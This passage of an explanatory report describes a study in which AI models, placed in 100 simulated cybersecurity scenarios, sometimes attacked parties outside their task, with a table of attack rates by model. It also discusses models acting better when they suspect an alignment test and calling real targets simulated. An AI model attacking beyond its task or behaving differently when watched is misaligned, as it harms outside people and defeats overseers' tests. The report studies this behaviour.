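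Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the problem extended beyond one recording. Each also started partway through a cybersecurity task, with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model reached the final stage of an attack on someone outside the task and, when it did not, the main reason for stopping in its written reasoning. The GPT models are from OpenAI and the others are from Anthropic.

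| Model | Runs | Reached the final stage | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
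| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A newer model is not necessarily safer. The rate rose from 0% to 7% to 32% over three OpenAI models, an increase the institute had already reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). GPT-5.5, which had the 0% rate, mostly stopped when it met an obstacle, so it might go further where the obstacles are smaller. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher over a longer horizon.

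Opus 5.5 had no failures in 300 runs, which would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 1% if the runs were independent. But the runs covered 100 scenarios three times each, and runs of the same scenario probably tend to have similar outcomes, so 3% is a safer limit.

Even that limit applies only if the model behaves in real use as it does in the test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were being tested for alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). In the replay of the original incident, this suspicion generally led models not to attack. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, but attacks in 10% of the rest. It would attack in 1% of all tests but in 10% of real cases, where it suspects nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that the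 newer models' lower attack rates reflect better alignment.

Awareness of a simulation can also bias the result upward, because a model may attack more readily if it treats its targets as unreal. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included statements that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32% could be too high. But Mythos 5 also described its real targets as simulated during the original incident, so a model that believes its targets are simulated may still attack real ones.

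Counting only the runs in which a model never mentions a test would not exclude every run in which it suspects one. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of its answers, although the question itself may have prompted some of those.
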